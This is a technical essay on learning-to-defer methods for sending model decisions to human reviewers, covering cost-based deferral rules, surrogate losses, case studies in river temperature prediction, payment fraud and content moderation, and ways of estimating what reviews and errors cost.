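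In one test, reviewers could check 20% of answers. The answers the probe selected included 45% of all errors, compared with 38% for a classifier trained on the output signals. The model was wrong about 30% of the time, so for every 1,000 answers, the same 200 reviews would catch about 135 errors instead of 114. That gain is useful, but AUC and a fixed review budget both test only how well scores rank answers. The operator would still have to calibrate the probe's scores before comparing them with a price.

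### Comparing the model with the reviewer

The system needs to estimate both whether the model will be wrong and whether the reviewer will be. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, define a *system loss* that covers both kinds of error. The system incurs the loss from the model's decision when it decides a case itself, and the loss from the reviewer's decision plus any charge for the review when it defers. Learning to defer aims to minimize the average of this loss.

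If every error costs 1 and a review costs c, the best rule is to defer when

P(reviewer is right) − P(model is right) > c,

where both probabilities are for the case at hand. Mozannar and Sontag derived this without the charge, and Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, added it. (Their "reviewer" is a larger and more expensive model, but the mathematics is the same.) If the model is 80% likely to be right and the reviewer 90%, the review is worth up to a tenth of the cost of an error.

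When errors have different costs, expected losses replace the probabilities, as in the payment example.

Chow's rule uses only the model's confidence. Jitkrittum and colleagues showed that this is good enough only when sorting cases by the model's chance of being right gives the same order as sorting them by the model's advantage over the reviewer. This holds, for example, when the reviewer is equally accurate on every case, even if imperfect, because a constant error rate only shifts the cut-off.

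A confidence rule can fail if the reviewer is a specialist who does worse than the model on cases outside their specialty, like the doctor with the rare melanoma. It can also fail when nobody can tell the right answer, because if the labels for some cases are close to random, the model's confidence on them will be low and the rule will send them all to a reviewer who will do no better.

Estimating the reviewer's accuracy is hard in its own way because reviewers often know things the model doesn't. A reviewer who can phone the customer will settle some payments easily but get no reply on others. As Mozannar and Sontag point out, the system has to predict when this extra information will help without seeing it.

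### Training a system to defer

The system loss is hard to train on directly because a small adjustment to a neural network usually changes no decisions, so counting errors gives no indication of which adjustments would help. Researchers therefore train on a smooth substitute, called a *surrogate loss*. A surrogate is *consistent* if minimizing it leads to the best deferral rule, given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model.

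Madras and colleagues trained a network to output both a prediction and a probability of deferring, and used that probability to take a weighted average of the model's loss and the reviewer's. Mozannar and Sontag proved that a version of this loss, extended to more than two classes, isn't consistent, because it measures the two decision-makers on different scales. The reviewer's loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, while the model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. A calibrated model that is 90% sure has an average loss of about 0.33, while a reviewer who is wrong 20% of the time has an average loss of 0.20. Minimizing the weighted average would therefore send the case to the reviewer, who is twice as likely as the model to get it wrong.

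In practice, the mismatch can also work in the other direction. When Mozannar and Sontag trained a network with this loss on the CIFAR-10 photographs, the network's loss on the training images fell towards zero while the reviewer's stayed the same, and it learned never to defer. On simple artificial data, however, the same loss came within about 2 percentage points of their own method.

Their alternative treats "defer" as one more answer that the classifier can give. The network divides a total share of 1 among the ordinary labels and "defer", and then picks whichever has the largest share. In every training case, the loss rewards it for giving a large share to the correct label. If the reviewer got that case right, it also rewards a large share for "defer":

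loss = −log(share of correct label) − [1 if the reviewer was right, otherwise 0] × log(share of "defer")

Let q be the probability that the reviewer is right. The loss is smallest when each label's share is its true probability divided by 1 + q, and the share of "defer" is q divided by 1 + q. Since all the shares have the same divisor, "defer" has the largest share exactly when the reviewer is more likely to be right than the most probable label. For a payment that is 70% likely to be honest and a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, the shares are 0.37 for honest, 0.16 for fraudulent and 0.47 for "defer", so the system asks the reviewer.

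A more general version of the loss handles unequal costs and a charge for review. It weights each possible action by how much cheaper it is than the worst action for that case. With a reviewer who never makes mistakes, the weights for the payment system are:

| | Approve | Deny | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment is fraudulent | 0 | 100 | 96 |
| Payment is honest | 20 | 0 | 16 |
| Average at fraud probability p | 20(1 − p) | 100p | 16 + 80p |

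Review has the highest average weight when p is between 0.04 and 0.80. The trained system therefore reproduces the rule given by comparing costs directly, as a consistent method should.

### When the reviewer's accuracy comes out above 100%

An operator may want to know how likely the reviewer is to be right, as well as who should decide. In Mozannar and Sontag's system, the estimated probability is the share of "defer" divided by the combined share of all other options. For the payment above, that is 0.47/0.53, or about 0.9. But training doesn't prevent the share of "defer" from exceeding one half, which would give a probability above 100%.

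Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found that an earlier method put the reviewer's chance of being right above 100% on 39.4% of test images in a CIFAR-10 experiment with a simulated reviewer. They proposed training a separate yes-or-no output for each label, and another for whether the reviewer will be right, so that each output is a proper probability. The average gap between the reviewer's predicted and actual accuracy was 3.01 percentage points, compared with 7.58 for the earlier method after its impossible values were capped at 100%. The new method was also about as accurate overall, and often more accurate.

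The older method's impossible probabilities may do no harm if reviews are free, because the system only has to pick the largest share, but they matter once a review has a price. To apply a new price to a trained system, an operator must compare the difference between the two probabilities with c, and an inflated probability for the reviewer makes too many reviews look worthwhile.

Consistency is also a limited guarantee, because it assumes a model flexible enough to represent the best rule. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) considers a limited class of models in which some combination of classifier and deferral rule makes no errors. A good loss ought to find that combination, and the paper proposes one that does. According to *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), neither Mozannar and Sontag's loss nor the one-vs-all loss has this property,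 and the 2023 paper left open whether any loss could have it and also be consistent. Theory alone therefore doesn't determine which loss an operator with a small model should choose.

### Whether to train the classifier and the deferral rule together

Mozannar and Sontag train the classifier and the deferral rule together, so that the classifier can specialize in the cases it won't defer. Their example has two groups of cases, a reviewer who is perfect on the larger group, and a classifier that can only separate cases with a straight line. Training the classifier alone fits one line to both groups, and that line suits neither. Joint training can leave the larger group to the reviewer and fit the line to the smaller group, which the classifier then gets entirely right.

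In 200 trials on artificial data of this kind, joint training was 6.39 percentage points more accurate on average than training separate models and comparing their confidence. But this gain came from a variant that trained the classifier only on cases the reviewer got wrong. The provably consistent version did no better than the separate models.

Joint training also helped when data was scarce. With 2,000 CIFAR-10 training images and a simulated reviewer who knew half the classes, the joint system was right 70.12% of the time and the separate models 62.33%. An experiment with real human labels is harder to interpret because the joint system was more accurate (96.29% compared with 95.09%) but also deferred more images (about 48% compared with 21%). It needed roughly 23 more reviews for each error it prevented. At $4 a review, that is about $93 per prevented error, which is just worth it if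 an error costs $100 but not if it costs $20.

Joint training has a drawback when reviewers are away. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, argue that it is unsuitable for real use because it makes the classifier worst at the cases it usually defers. Suppose the payment system sends its 600 hardest payments to reviewers each day. A classifier trained on all payments might get 70% of these right, and a jointly trained one only 55%. On a normal day nobody would notice the difference, because reviewers decide those payments. On a day without reviewers, the first classifier would make 180 mistakes on them and the second 270.

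Madras and colleagues suggested a partial remedy: stop the training signal for deferral from reaching the classifier, so that the classifier still predicts well on its own. Two-stage training goes further by training the classifier on all the data first, then leaving it fixed and training only the deferral rule. This also suits operators who can't afford to retrain a large model or who buy one from someone else.

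Alves and colleagues train one model to predict fraud and another to predict whether a given analyst will be right about a given alert, and then assign the cases. Their method needs only one analyst's opinion on each past case, whereas earlier methods for teams needed every analyst's opinion on every case. In simulated fraud reviews with teams of nine artificial analysts, it reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses no trained deferral model. It uses the classifier to produce a short list of plausible labels, then picks the expert who is best at telling those labels apart.

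Two-stage training looks like the better default for most approve-or-deny systems, because a classifier that works by itself makes it easier to cope when reviewers are on holiday, queues overflow or prices change. Joint training is easier to justify when the model is small, data is scarce and reviewers are always available.

### The Columbia River study

Yu and colleagues tested whether a separately trained error model lowers the total cost of decisions. Their classifier used weather and river flow to predict whether the water would be warmer than 18°C. The system can declare the day safe, declare it too warm or pay for a review, so the decision has the same form as in an approve-or-deny system.

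The records run from 1996 to 2024 and cover August to November, when the salmon migrate. Yu and colleagues trained the classifier on days before 2011, used 2011 to 2014 for calibration, and tested on 1,208 days from 2015 onwards. They then kept the classifier fixed. The error model used six groups of signals, including the classifier's confidence, how much its component models disagreed, and how far the day's conditions were from those in the training data.

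The error model ranked mistakes slightly better than confidence did, with an AUC of 0.889 compared with 0.869. It still cost more per day. The table splits each policy's cost, measured in reviews, into the reviews themselves and the mistakes:

| Policy | Reviews per day | Cost of mistakes per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic, with a cost-sensitive cut-off | 0 | 0.596 | 0.596 |
| Chow's rule, using the classifier's confidence | 0.310 | 0.106 | 0.416 |
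| Learned error model | 0.440 | 0.127 | 0.567 |

The error model asked for about 157 more reviews than Chow's rule over the test period, and the cost of those reviews accounts for most of the difference between the two policies. The extra reviews didn't reduce the cost of mistakes. The difference in that cost is too small to mean much, since a single missed warm day costs as much as 100 reviews and adds 0.083 to the daily average. Compared with having no reviewers, the error model saved about 5% and Chow's rule saved about 30%.

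A better ranking can lead to worse decisions because AUC gives equal weight to every pair of days. A model improves its AUC by ranking a day with a 40% risk of error above one with a 20% risk. But if the classifier has called both days safe, the system should review both anyway, because the cut-off for a "safe" prediction is 1%. For these predictions, the error model needs to distinguish a risk of 0.5% from one of 2%, and it had only about 98 errors to learn this from. In a group of 200 days, a risk of 0.5% produces one error on average and a risk of 2% produces four, and chance can easily hide that difference.

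Yu and colleagues also tested versions of the Mozannar–Sontag and one-vs-all losses. These cost 1.048 and 1.310 a day, considerably more than using no reviewers. This is weak evidence about joint training, because the classifier was fixed and only the deferral part was trained. Both losses also weight every error equally, although Yu and colleagues chose the final thresholds by cost.

With the deliberately overconfident classifier, the error model cut the cost from 1.478 to 0.566. Across 12 others, it had a lower cost than Chow's rule for six. Poor calibration is therefore a reason to try an error model, but it didn't reliably predict which of the 12 would benefit.

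Yu and colleagues tested whether the extra signals caused the gains by recalibrating the classifier's confidence separately for "safe" and "too warm" predictions, using the same data. This simpler method also beat Chow's rule for six of the 12 classifiers. On average it cost 0.008 a day less than the full error model, though the uncertainty range just includes zero. Most of the error model's benefit seems to come from learning how often the classifier is wrong at each level of confidence, which an operator can do with much less effort.

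Improving the classifier itself may be the best option. Yu and colleagues deliberately withheld the date from their classifier, and a model that used only the month was right 94.1% of the time, compared with 92.7% for theirs. Higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean lower cost, but an operator should probably check whether the classifier is missing similarly useful information before building a second model to predict its mistakes.

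### Where learned deferral does better

Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) report results much more favourable to learned rules in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*. Their two-stage method estimates whether a case looks more like those the model handles well or those the expert handles well. They tested it on photographs and medical images, with a larger neural network as the expert, and measured accuracy at every deferral rate.

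On clean data, Soen and colleagues' method, the other learned rules and deferring by confidence alone performed similarly. When they made the data harder, by adding wrong labels, making some classes rare or turning the expert into a specialist, their method came first or second and consistently beat deferring by confidence. On a set of skin images with a specialist expert, deferring by confidence did extremely badly.

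Learned rules sometimes failed too. One directly estimates the difference in accuracy between the expert and the model. It beat Soen and colleagues' own method in two of the harder settings but failed badly on tissue images with a specialist expert, possibly because it overfitted its training data. An operator who adopts a learned rule should also run a confidence rule as a check, which costs almost nothing.

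These results are compatible with the river study. Yu and colleagues' simulated reviewer was equally accurate on every day, which is the condition under which Jitkrittum and colleagues proved that confidence is enough. The study therefore couldn't show the main advantage of learning to defer, which comes from learning about the reviewer. In this setting, an error model must improve calibration to be worth using, and with a cut-off of 1% and about 98 errors to learn from, it may not. In Wang's experiment, by contrast, the models' confidence carried little information about their confident mistakes, so another source of information could add much more.

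How often learned deferral is the better choice in practice depends on how much reviewers' accuracy varies across types of case. Soen and colleagues created their specialists by removing most of the training examples outside a speciality, which probably made them differ much more sharply than fraud analysts with the same training would. A merchant can measure the variation from its own records by comparing reviewers' error rates across types of payment. If the rates are similar, recalibrated confidence is probably enough. If reviewers are right 95% of the time on one type and 70% on another, a rule that ignores the difference will waste many reviews.

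### Unfamiliar data

All these estimates assume that new cases resemble the old ones. Rabanser and Papernot treat a change in the data as a separate source of error that better confidence scores don't remove. The AUC of Wang's probe fell by 0.07 to 0.16 when it was moved between two sets of financial questions, although both came from real company filings. That drop is enough to erase much or all of the probe's lead over the models' output signals.

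Yu and colleagues tested a larger change by applying their Columbia River system, without retraining, to ten other river stations. The classifier was wrong on 33.6% to 82.8% of days across these stations. Chow's rule sent only 8.2% to 35.6% of days to review, because the classifier's confidence stayed high when it was wrong. The rule wasn't the cheapest policy at any station. An error model can fail in the same way, by assigning low risk to conditions absent from its training data.

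To guard against this, Yu and colleagues added a check that measures how far each day's conditions are from the training data. If the distance is too large, the system sets the chance of error to at least 50%, whatever the error model estimates. At these costs, that always leads to a review when the reviewer is perfect. The check flagged every day at all ten stations, so the system reviewed everything at a cost of exactly 1 a day. This was the cheapest policy at eight stations, and the one-vs-all method was cheaper at the other two.

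The system did well at those stations because it detected that its predictions there were unreliable, but it could not identify which days most needed a reviewer. When Yu and colleagues forced every policy to review the same share of days, the error model and Chow's rule performed almost identically. With reviewers who were right 80% of the time, neither was the best policy at any review rate they tried.

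The check also raises costs on familiar data. As Yu and colleagues made it stricter, the share of ordinary Columbia River days that it flagged rose from 1.2% to 16.6%, and the daily cost rose from 0.565 to 0.593, almost as high as with no reviewers. The check also can't detect every change. If thieves start making purchases that look exactly like ordinary ones, it will treat those purchases as familiar even though they are fraudulent.

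When a merchant starts selling in a new country, this kind of check might send all 10,000 of a day's payments to review, which would cost $40,000 instead of the usual $2,400. Few review teams could handle that many payments for even a day. It is more realistic to start with a small share of the new traffic, review all of it, and use the findings to recalibrate the model before letting in the rest.

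## Estimating what a review costs

Besides probabilities, the payment system's rule uses three dollar figures: $4 for a review, $100 for a wrong approval and $20 for a wrong denial. The example takes these as given, but a real operator has to work them out from payroll records, dispute files and guesses about customers who never came back.

### From minutes to dollars

Most of the cost of a review is usually somebody's time, which costs more than the hourly wage suggests. Suppose a reviewer costs $27 an hour in pay, benefits and payroll taxes, but spends only three-quarters of those hours on cases. An hour of actual reviewing then costs $36 (a *loaded* wage), and a four-minute review costs $2.40. The payment system's $4 might break down like this:

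| Part of the cost | Assumption | Per review |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's time | 4 minutes at $36 an hour | $2.40 |
| Tools and training | $300 a day, spread over 600 reviews | $0.50 |
| Second opinions | 1 case in 10 goes to a senior reviewer, at $5 | $0.50 |
| Delay | 3% of customers cancel while they wait, at $20 each | $0.60 |

The reviewer's time is the easiest of these costs to measure. Delay is the hardest, and it can be the largest. If 15% of customers cancelled instead of 3%, delay would cost $3 a review, more than the reviewer's time. The harm from delay also depends on the field. Holding a payment mainly harms honest customers, but leaving a reported post up during review does the most harm when the post really is a threat.

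The cost of handling appeals mostly belongs with the cost of denying, because customers can appeal automatic denials as well as reviewers' denials. Only the extra appeals that reviews generate belong in the review cost. Yu and colleagues include the expected loss from reviewers' mistakes in the cost of deferring a case. An operator that does the same has to leave that loss out of the $4, or it will count it twice.

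### What reviews cost in practice

Published figures for a single review run from less than $1 to more than $50. The lowest come from Zefr, a company that helps advertisers keep their ads away from unsuitable videos. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) reports that professional reviewers labelled 1,500 social media videos for $974, or about 65 cents each. The reviewers watched at most the first 60 seconds of each video. At $20 an hour, 65 cents pays for about two minutes of work.

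These reviewers were also accurate. A senior colleague who checked a sample found that they caught 97% of the risky videos and that 98% of the videos they flagged were risky. But the 65 cents is only review time multiplied by an hourly rate, so it leaves out tools, training and delay. It also leaves out the harm that disturbing videos do to the people who watch them all day, which Levi and colleagues mention as a drawback of human moderation. Some of that harm probably costs the employer money through sick leave and resignations.

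The six language models in the same study cost between $25 and $459 for all 1,500 videos. The system has to run the model on every case to find out which ones to defer, so a review adds the reviewer's full cost to the model's.

Fraud reviews cost more. *Microsoft Uses Machine Learning and Optimization to Reduce E-Commerce Fraud* reports an average cost of $3 to $20 per manual review, plus a delay of two to six hours for the customer. With error costs of $100 and $20, a $3 review is worth buying for any payment with p between 0.03 and 0.85, but a $20 review is never worth buying, because even a perfect review saves at most $16.67. An operator with these error costs therefore can't tell from the industry range alone whether it should have a review team.

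Expert reviews cost even more. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) uses salaries, working hours and reading time to estimate that one scientist's review of one proposal costs $54.90. The proposals are requests for time on instruments at laboratories such as the Spallation Neutron Source in Tennessee. If three scientists review each proposal, each decision costs about $165.

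These figures differ too much for an operator to rely on another company's. It would get a better estimate by timing its own reviewers for a week or two, especially if it records the times separately for cases near each cut-off.

### Average cost and the cost of one more review

The rule uses the cost of one additional review, whereas payroll records give the average cost. Tools and training for the payment system cost $300 a day whether it sends 600 or 601 payments to reviewers. If the reviewers are already on shift and have time to spare, their pay stays the same too, and the extra review costs only the 60 cents of delay. If the extra review needs overtime at time and a half, the reviewer's time alone could cost $3.60.

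The right figure depends on the decision. When setting tonight's cut-offs, the operator should leave out costs it will pay anyway. When planning next year's staffing, it should count almost everything in the table, because it can hire more or fewer reviewers. Pricing a review at only 60 cents would widen the review band to between 0.006 and 0.97, which would soon use up the reviewers' spare time. After that, each extra review would displace another, and the operator would have to add a shadow price.

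The benefit of reviews has an average and a margin as well. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, derive a break-even price for a whole review programme:

break-even price = (error cost per case without reviews − error cost per case with reviews) / deferral rate

Suppose mistakes on 10,000 payments cost $9,000 a day with the best automatic cut-off, and $3,000 a day if reviewers also check 600 of them. The saving is 60 cents a payment and the deferral rate is 6%, so the break-even price is $10 a review. At $4 a review, the team saves $3,600 a day after its own cost.

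But this doesn't make 600 the right number of reviews. If the 100 least useful ones save only $2 each, the operator loses $200 a day on them, and the average of $10 hides it. The system that Singh and colleagues study can't correct this by itself. It uses conformal prediction, a method that lists every answer it can't rule out at a chosen error rate, and defers whenever the list contains both answers or neither. The price of a review plays no part in choosing the cases, so the break-even price can only tell an operator whether to keep all the reviews or none. (Singh and colleagues assume their costs and don't measure them.)

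It is easy to make the same mistake with merchants' own statistics, which are averages over the whole review band. In the survey for Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026), merchants screened an average of 21% of orders by hand and declined 18% of those. At $4 a review, that is about $22 for each declined order, which looks cheap if a wrong approval costs $100. Orders just above the lower cut-off are far less likely to be fraudulent than the average reviewed order, however, and those are the orders a merchant would stop reviewing if it raised the cut-off.

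### What a wrong decision costs

An operator only needs to know the cost of each type of error as a multiple of the cost of a review. The cost of a wrong approval is easier to estimate than that of a wrong denial because wrong approvals leave records. When a thief buys something online with a stolen card, the cardholder disputes the charge and the bank takes the money back from the merchant (a *chargeback*). The merchant loses the goods and usually pays a fee as well. *Microsoft Uses Machine Learning and Optimization to Reduce E-Commerce Fraud* estimates that penalties and handling add 94 cents to every dollar lost to fraud. On that estimate, a wrong approval that costs $100 in total includes a fraud loss of about $52.

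Handling a dispute over a small order can cost more than the goods. Merchants in Visa's survey estimated that resolving a dispute costs an average of $82 when the customer received the goods and is abusing the dispute process. Disputes over stolen cards may cost more or less.

Wrong approvals can also reduce later sales. Banks that see more fraud from a merchant begin to refuse more of its payments, including honest ones. In Microsoft's data, a chargeback rate one percentage point higher went with an authorisation rate about 15 points lower. For a merchant with 10,000 payments of equal size, that would mean 100 more frauds and 1,500 more refusals. If every refusal lost an honest sale worth $20, the refusals would cost $30,000, or $300 for each extra fraud. Adding this to the direct loss would raise the cost of a wrong approval from $100 to $400 and lower the first cut-off from 0.04 to 0.01.

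The $300 figure is rough because it comes from a correlation at one company, and some refused customers will pay another way. But even if the true figure is a third as large, the indirect loss is as big as the direct one, and a merchant that counts only chargebacks will miss it.

The cost of wrong denials is harder to estimate because nobody sees them. In Visa's survey, about two-thirds of merchants put their rate of wrongly rejected orders between 2% and 10%, a wide range for a figure so important to the calculation.

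Li and colleagues got around this with an experiment. In a sample of at most 3% of the transactions in one part of Microsoft's online business, they approved every order that would otherwise have been rejected, then waited to see which ones led to chargebacks. This shows how many honest orders the existing system turns away, but it also lets some fraudulent ones through.

The experiment doesn't measure what happens to a customer after a refusal, so the merchant has to add that cost separately. For example, if an order has a margin of $8, and a refusal carries a 10% chance of losing a customer whose future orders are worth $120, a wrong denial costs $20.

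A small mistake in the review cost does little damage. If a review costs $4 but the operator believes it costs $5, the band runs from 0.05 to 0.75 instead of from 0.04 to 0.80. The system then automatically decides some payments it should send to review, but only those whose best automatic decision has an expected loss between $4 and $5, so it wastes at most $1 on each, on average. A large mistake in an error cost is more serious. If a wrong approval costs $400 but the operator uses $100, the system will approve a payment at p = 0.039 and lose $15.60 on average to avoid a $4 review.

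### How Microsoft counted other people's decisions

In the simple rule, approving an order settles it. At Microsoft, a bank could still refuse the order, and a review could end in a mistake. Li and colleagues put both possibilities into the expected profit of each option:

- Approving earns the margin if the bank authorises the order and it is honest, and loses the cost of the goods and fees if the bank authorises it and it is fraudulent.
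- Reviewing earns or loses the same amounts, but only on orders that the reviewer also approves. It also costs the price of a review whenever the bank authorises the order.
- Rejecting earns nothing.

The bank sees each order before the reviewer does, so Microsoft doesn't pay to review orders the bank has refused. The system estimates these probabilities from past orders with the same risk score. If reviewers tend to reject honest orders at a certain score, the estimated profit from reviewing orders with that score is lower.

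A bank's authorisation check can change which orders are worth reviewing. Suppose the margin is $20, a fraud loses $100, a review costs $4, and reviewers approve 90% of honest orders and 10% of frauds. Without a bank, reviewing is best when p is between about 0.065 and 0.50. If a bank first authorises 95% of honest orders but only 60% of frauds, the range moves to between about 0.10 and 0.61. The lower limit rises because the bank stops some frauds for free, which makes approving without review safer. The upper limit rises because an order the bank has authorised is more likely to be honest, so a review is more likely to save a sale.

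Li and colleagues tested three versions over 14 weeks. The simplest estimated the probabilities only from orders old enough for any chargeback to have arrived. The second also used early signs from recent orders, and the third was designed to predict how its decisions would change how banks and reviewers behaved later.

| Version | Change in reviews | Change in losses from wrong denials | Extra profit on the sample |
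|---|---|---|---|
| Older orders only | −93.0% | +9.5% | $79,962 |
| With recent orders | −64.2% | −4.7% | $97,863 |
| With predicted reactions | −64.7% | −3.1% | $96,693 |

All three cut reviews heavily because the data showed that reviewers were rejecting too many honest orders. The simplest version went too far, and its losses from wrong denials rose. (Li and colleagues also estimate an annual gain of about $12 million for each of the other two, but this scales up a gain of less than $100,000 on a small sample.)

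Predicting how banks and reviewers would react added no profit, but the test could hardly have shown a benefit. To compare the versions fairly, Li and colleagues used the same bank and reviewer decisions on each order for every version, so a version that sent the banks fewer frauds couldn't earn the banks' trust. The results support including reviewers' and banks' decisions in the calculation, but they don't show whether it is worth forecasting how those decisions will change.

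The company later reported much larger totals. *Microsoft Uses Machine Learning and Optimization to Reduce E-Commerce Fraud* reports that improvements to the whole fraud system between 2016 and 2018 saved $75 million in fraud losses, while manual reviews fell from 550,000 to 240,000. It values the saving on reviews at more than $1.44 million, at $3 per review. The drop of 310,000 reviews explains only $930,000 of that, and the rest may come from reviews that growing sales would otherwise have required. On either figure, most of the savings came from preventing errors. A company in this position should care more about whether its reviewers make the right decisions than about what they cost.

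### The price implied by an existing cut-off

An operator's confidence threshold implies a ratio between the cost of a review and the cost of an error, even if the operator has never estimated either. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives the same threshold as Chow's rule for software agents that have to decide whether to act without asking. If an agent acts alone whenever it is at least 95% sure, its operator is treating a review as costing a twentieth as much as an error.

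For a system with two cut-offs, the operator can do this at each one, using the observed fraud rate there instead of relying on the scores, which may be badly calibrated. Suppose 20 of 500 payments approved just below the lower cut-off turn out to be fraudulent. At $100 per fraud, that 4% rate implies a review price of $4. Because the estimate rests on only 20 frauds, the true figure could be anywhere from about $2.40 to $5.60.

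Reviewers' mistakes lower the implied price of a review, sometimes by a lot. With perfect reviewers, the earlier cut-offs of 0.10 and 0.90 implied review prices of $10 and $2. If reviewers get 5% of cases wrong, the lower cut-off implies $8.60 and the upper one implies −$2.60. A negative price means the operator would lose money by using reviewers at that cut-off even if reviews were free. At p = 0.90, denying a payment loses $2 on average, while sending it to a reviewer loses about $4.60, of which $4.50 comes from approving frauds and 10 cents from refusing honest customers.

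An implied price can differ from the measured cost for a good reason. If the implied price is $10 and a review costs $4, the operator may have too few reviewers, and the other $6 may be the shadow price of reviewer capacity. It is harder to justify two cut-offs that imply very different prices, because a slot in the queue is worth the same for payments at either end of the band. Either one of the cut-offs is wrong, or the operator is assuming error costs that it hasn't written down.

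### The Zefr moderation study

Most experiments on deferral use invented costs. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) tried to base theirs on a real business, Zefr, where most of the team worked. They trained a second model to predict when a language model had moderated a text or video wrongly, and sent the most likely mistakes to reviewers. They priced a review as the time it took multiplied by an hourly rate, and an error as the revenue Zefr could expect to lose when undetected mistakes drove customers away. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error.

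On a collection of English texts, the published cost of never using a reviewer is $127 for 150 errors, which implies about 85 cents per error and about 54 cents per review. The review cost is close to the earlier figure of 65 cents for a video, but Bachar and colleagues used the same ratio for short texts, which reviewers can presumably judge faster.

Their most striking result is for the language model gpt-4o-mini on these texts. The published cost is $38 with the second model, compared with $132 for the best rule based on the language model's own confidence, a saving of 71%. The formula behind both figures is:

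cost = error price × missed errors + (review price − error price) × caught errors + review price × needless reviews

The formula counts every error twice. An operator can measure either total cost, which includes a charge for each missed error, or the change in cost from never using reviewers, which includes a credit for each caught error. Each measure needs only one of these terms, but the formula includes both, so catching one more error lowers the result by twice the cost of an error.

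The published accuracy scores and review counts are enough to redo the sum. They imply that the second model caught 105 of the 150 errors and the confidence rule caught 117. With the price of one error as the unit, the costs are:

| Policy | Reviews | Missed errors | Cost by the published formula | Cost with each error counted once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never review | 0 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Best confidence rule | 331 | 33 | 128 | 245 |
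| Second model | 148 | 45 | 35 | 140 |

The second model saves 73% compared with the confidence rule under the published formula, close to the reported 71%, so the reconstructed counts are probably about right. The saving is 43% when each error is counted once. It is only about 7%, or roughly $9 on 900 decisions, compared with never using a reviewer. The second model is still much better at finding errors, since it caught nearly as many with less than half the reviews. But the confidence rule was a weak baseline, because it cost far more than having no reviewers.

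Bachar and colleagues also used the formula to set the threshold for sending a case to a person, which encourages too many reviews. Under the published formula, a review appears worthwhile once an answer has a 32% chance of being wrong, but at a price of 0.64 it is worthwhile only when that chance is above 64%.

There is a more basic problem with a ratio of 0.64. It is above the limit of half an error for questions with two possible answers and equal error costs, so keeping or reversing the model's answer is always cheaper than a review. Of the 148 answers that the second model sent to reviewers, 105 were wrong. Reversing all 148 would have corrected those and spoiled the other 43, leaving 88 errors in total and no reviews to pay for. That is well below 140. (The language model could also answer "inconclusive", which can't be reversed, so the real gain would be smaller.)

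The check published by Bachar and colleagues doesn't support their claim that changing the ratio of review cost to error cost doesn't alter which methods do best. It gives gpt-4o-mini a cost of 78 when a review costs 0.4 times as much as an error, 38 at 0.64 and 178 at 0.9. The decisions are the same in all three cases, so a more expensive review should only raise the cost, but the cost falls between 0.4 and 0.64.

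### Whose losses count

The 85 cents is what an error costs Zefr. An advertiser whose ad ran beside footage of a killing would probably put the cost higher, and so might someone whose harmless video lost its advertising. Zefr's estimate includes their losses only if they are customers who leave because of the error.

Who bears a loss often depends on rules unrelated to the harm. If a thief uses a stolen card, the bank usually bears the loss when the purchase is in a shop, and the merchant usually bears it when the purchase is online. A shop that counted only its own losses would therefore have little reason to check cards, while an online merchant has good reason to pay reviewers. Chargebacks help make online merchants' decisions better for everyone, because a merchant that approves a fraudulent payment bears the loss.

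Honest customers have no equivalent of a chargeback when a merchant refuses them. Suppose a wrong denial costs the merchant $20 and the customer $60 in lost time and a missed flight. Counting both losses raises the upper cut-off from 0.80 to 0.95, so the system would review many payments that it now denies automatically. It also raises the maximum value of a perfect review from $16.67 to about $44. A merchant that counts only its own losses will therefore deny too many people without review, unless the law already requires it.

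Firms can also underestimate the cost of reviewing by leaving out part of it. When a US health insurer asks a doctor to justify a treatment, the doctor's staff have to find the records and answer questions, and the insurer doesn't pay for their time. According to CAQH (2025), which surveys the cost of healthcare administration, medical providers spend an average of about $8 on a manual transaction and about $3 on an electronic one. These averages cover everything from checking a patient's insurance to chasing a payment, and justifying a disputed treatment probably takes much longer.

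If a $4 review also took $8 of somebody else's time, its full cost would be $12, enough to shrink the payment system's review band by more than half. An insurer would order too many reviews if it ignored the $8, and too few if it ignored the harm to patients from wrong denials. If it ignored both, it might by luck order about the right number.

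## How the price changes the share of cases sent to reviewers

Raising the price of a review from $4 to $12 removes more than half of the payment system's review band, but the number of reviews could fall by a tenth or by nine-tenths. The size of the drop depends on how many payments have probabilities in the removed parts of the band.

Suppose the system handles these 10,000 payments in a day:

| Payments | p | Cheaper automatic decision | Expected loss per payment |
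|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.01 | Approve | $1 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | Approve | $5 |
| 500 | 0.15 | Approve | $15 |
| 300 | 0.40 | Deny | $12 |
| 200 | 0.90 | Deny | $2 |

A perfect review prevents the whole loss in the last column, so the system should buy one whenever its price is lower than that figure. This gives the following demand for reviews:

| Price of a review | Reviews | Cost of reviews | Cost of mistakes | Total |
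|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 10,000 | $5,000 | $0 | $5,000 |
| $1.50 | 2,000 | $3,000 | $8,000 | $11,000 |
| $4 | 1,800 | $7,200 | $8,400 | $15,600 |
| $6 | 800 | $4,800 | $13,400 | $18,200 |
| $13 | 500 | $6,500 | $17,000 | $23,500 |
| $16 | 0 | $0 | $24,500 | $24,500 |

Raising the price from $6 to $11 changes no decisions. But raising it from $4.90 to $5.10 cuts the number of reviews from 1,800 to 800, because 1,000 payments have an expected loss of exactly $5.

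That drop matters more for staffing than for the total cost. If a review costs $4.90 but the operator prices it at $5.10, the system skips 1,000 reviews a day that would each have saved 10 cents more than they cost. The operator loses only $100 a day, but more than half of its reviewers have nothing to do. The number of reviews changes most at prices where reviewing the affected cases saves about as much as it costs.

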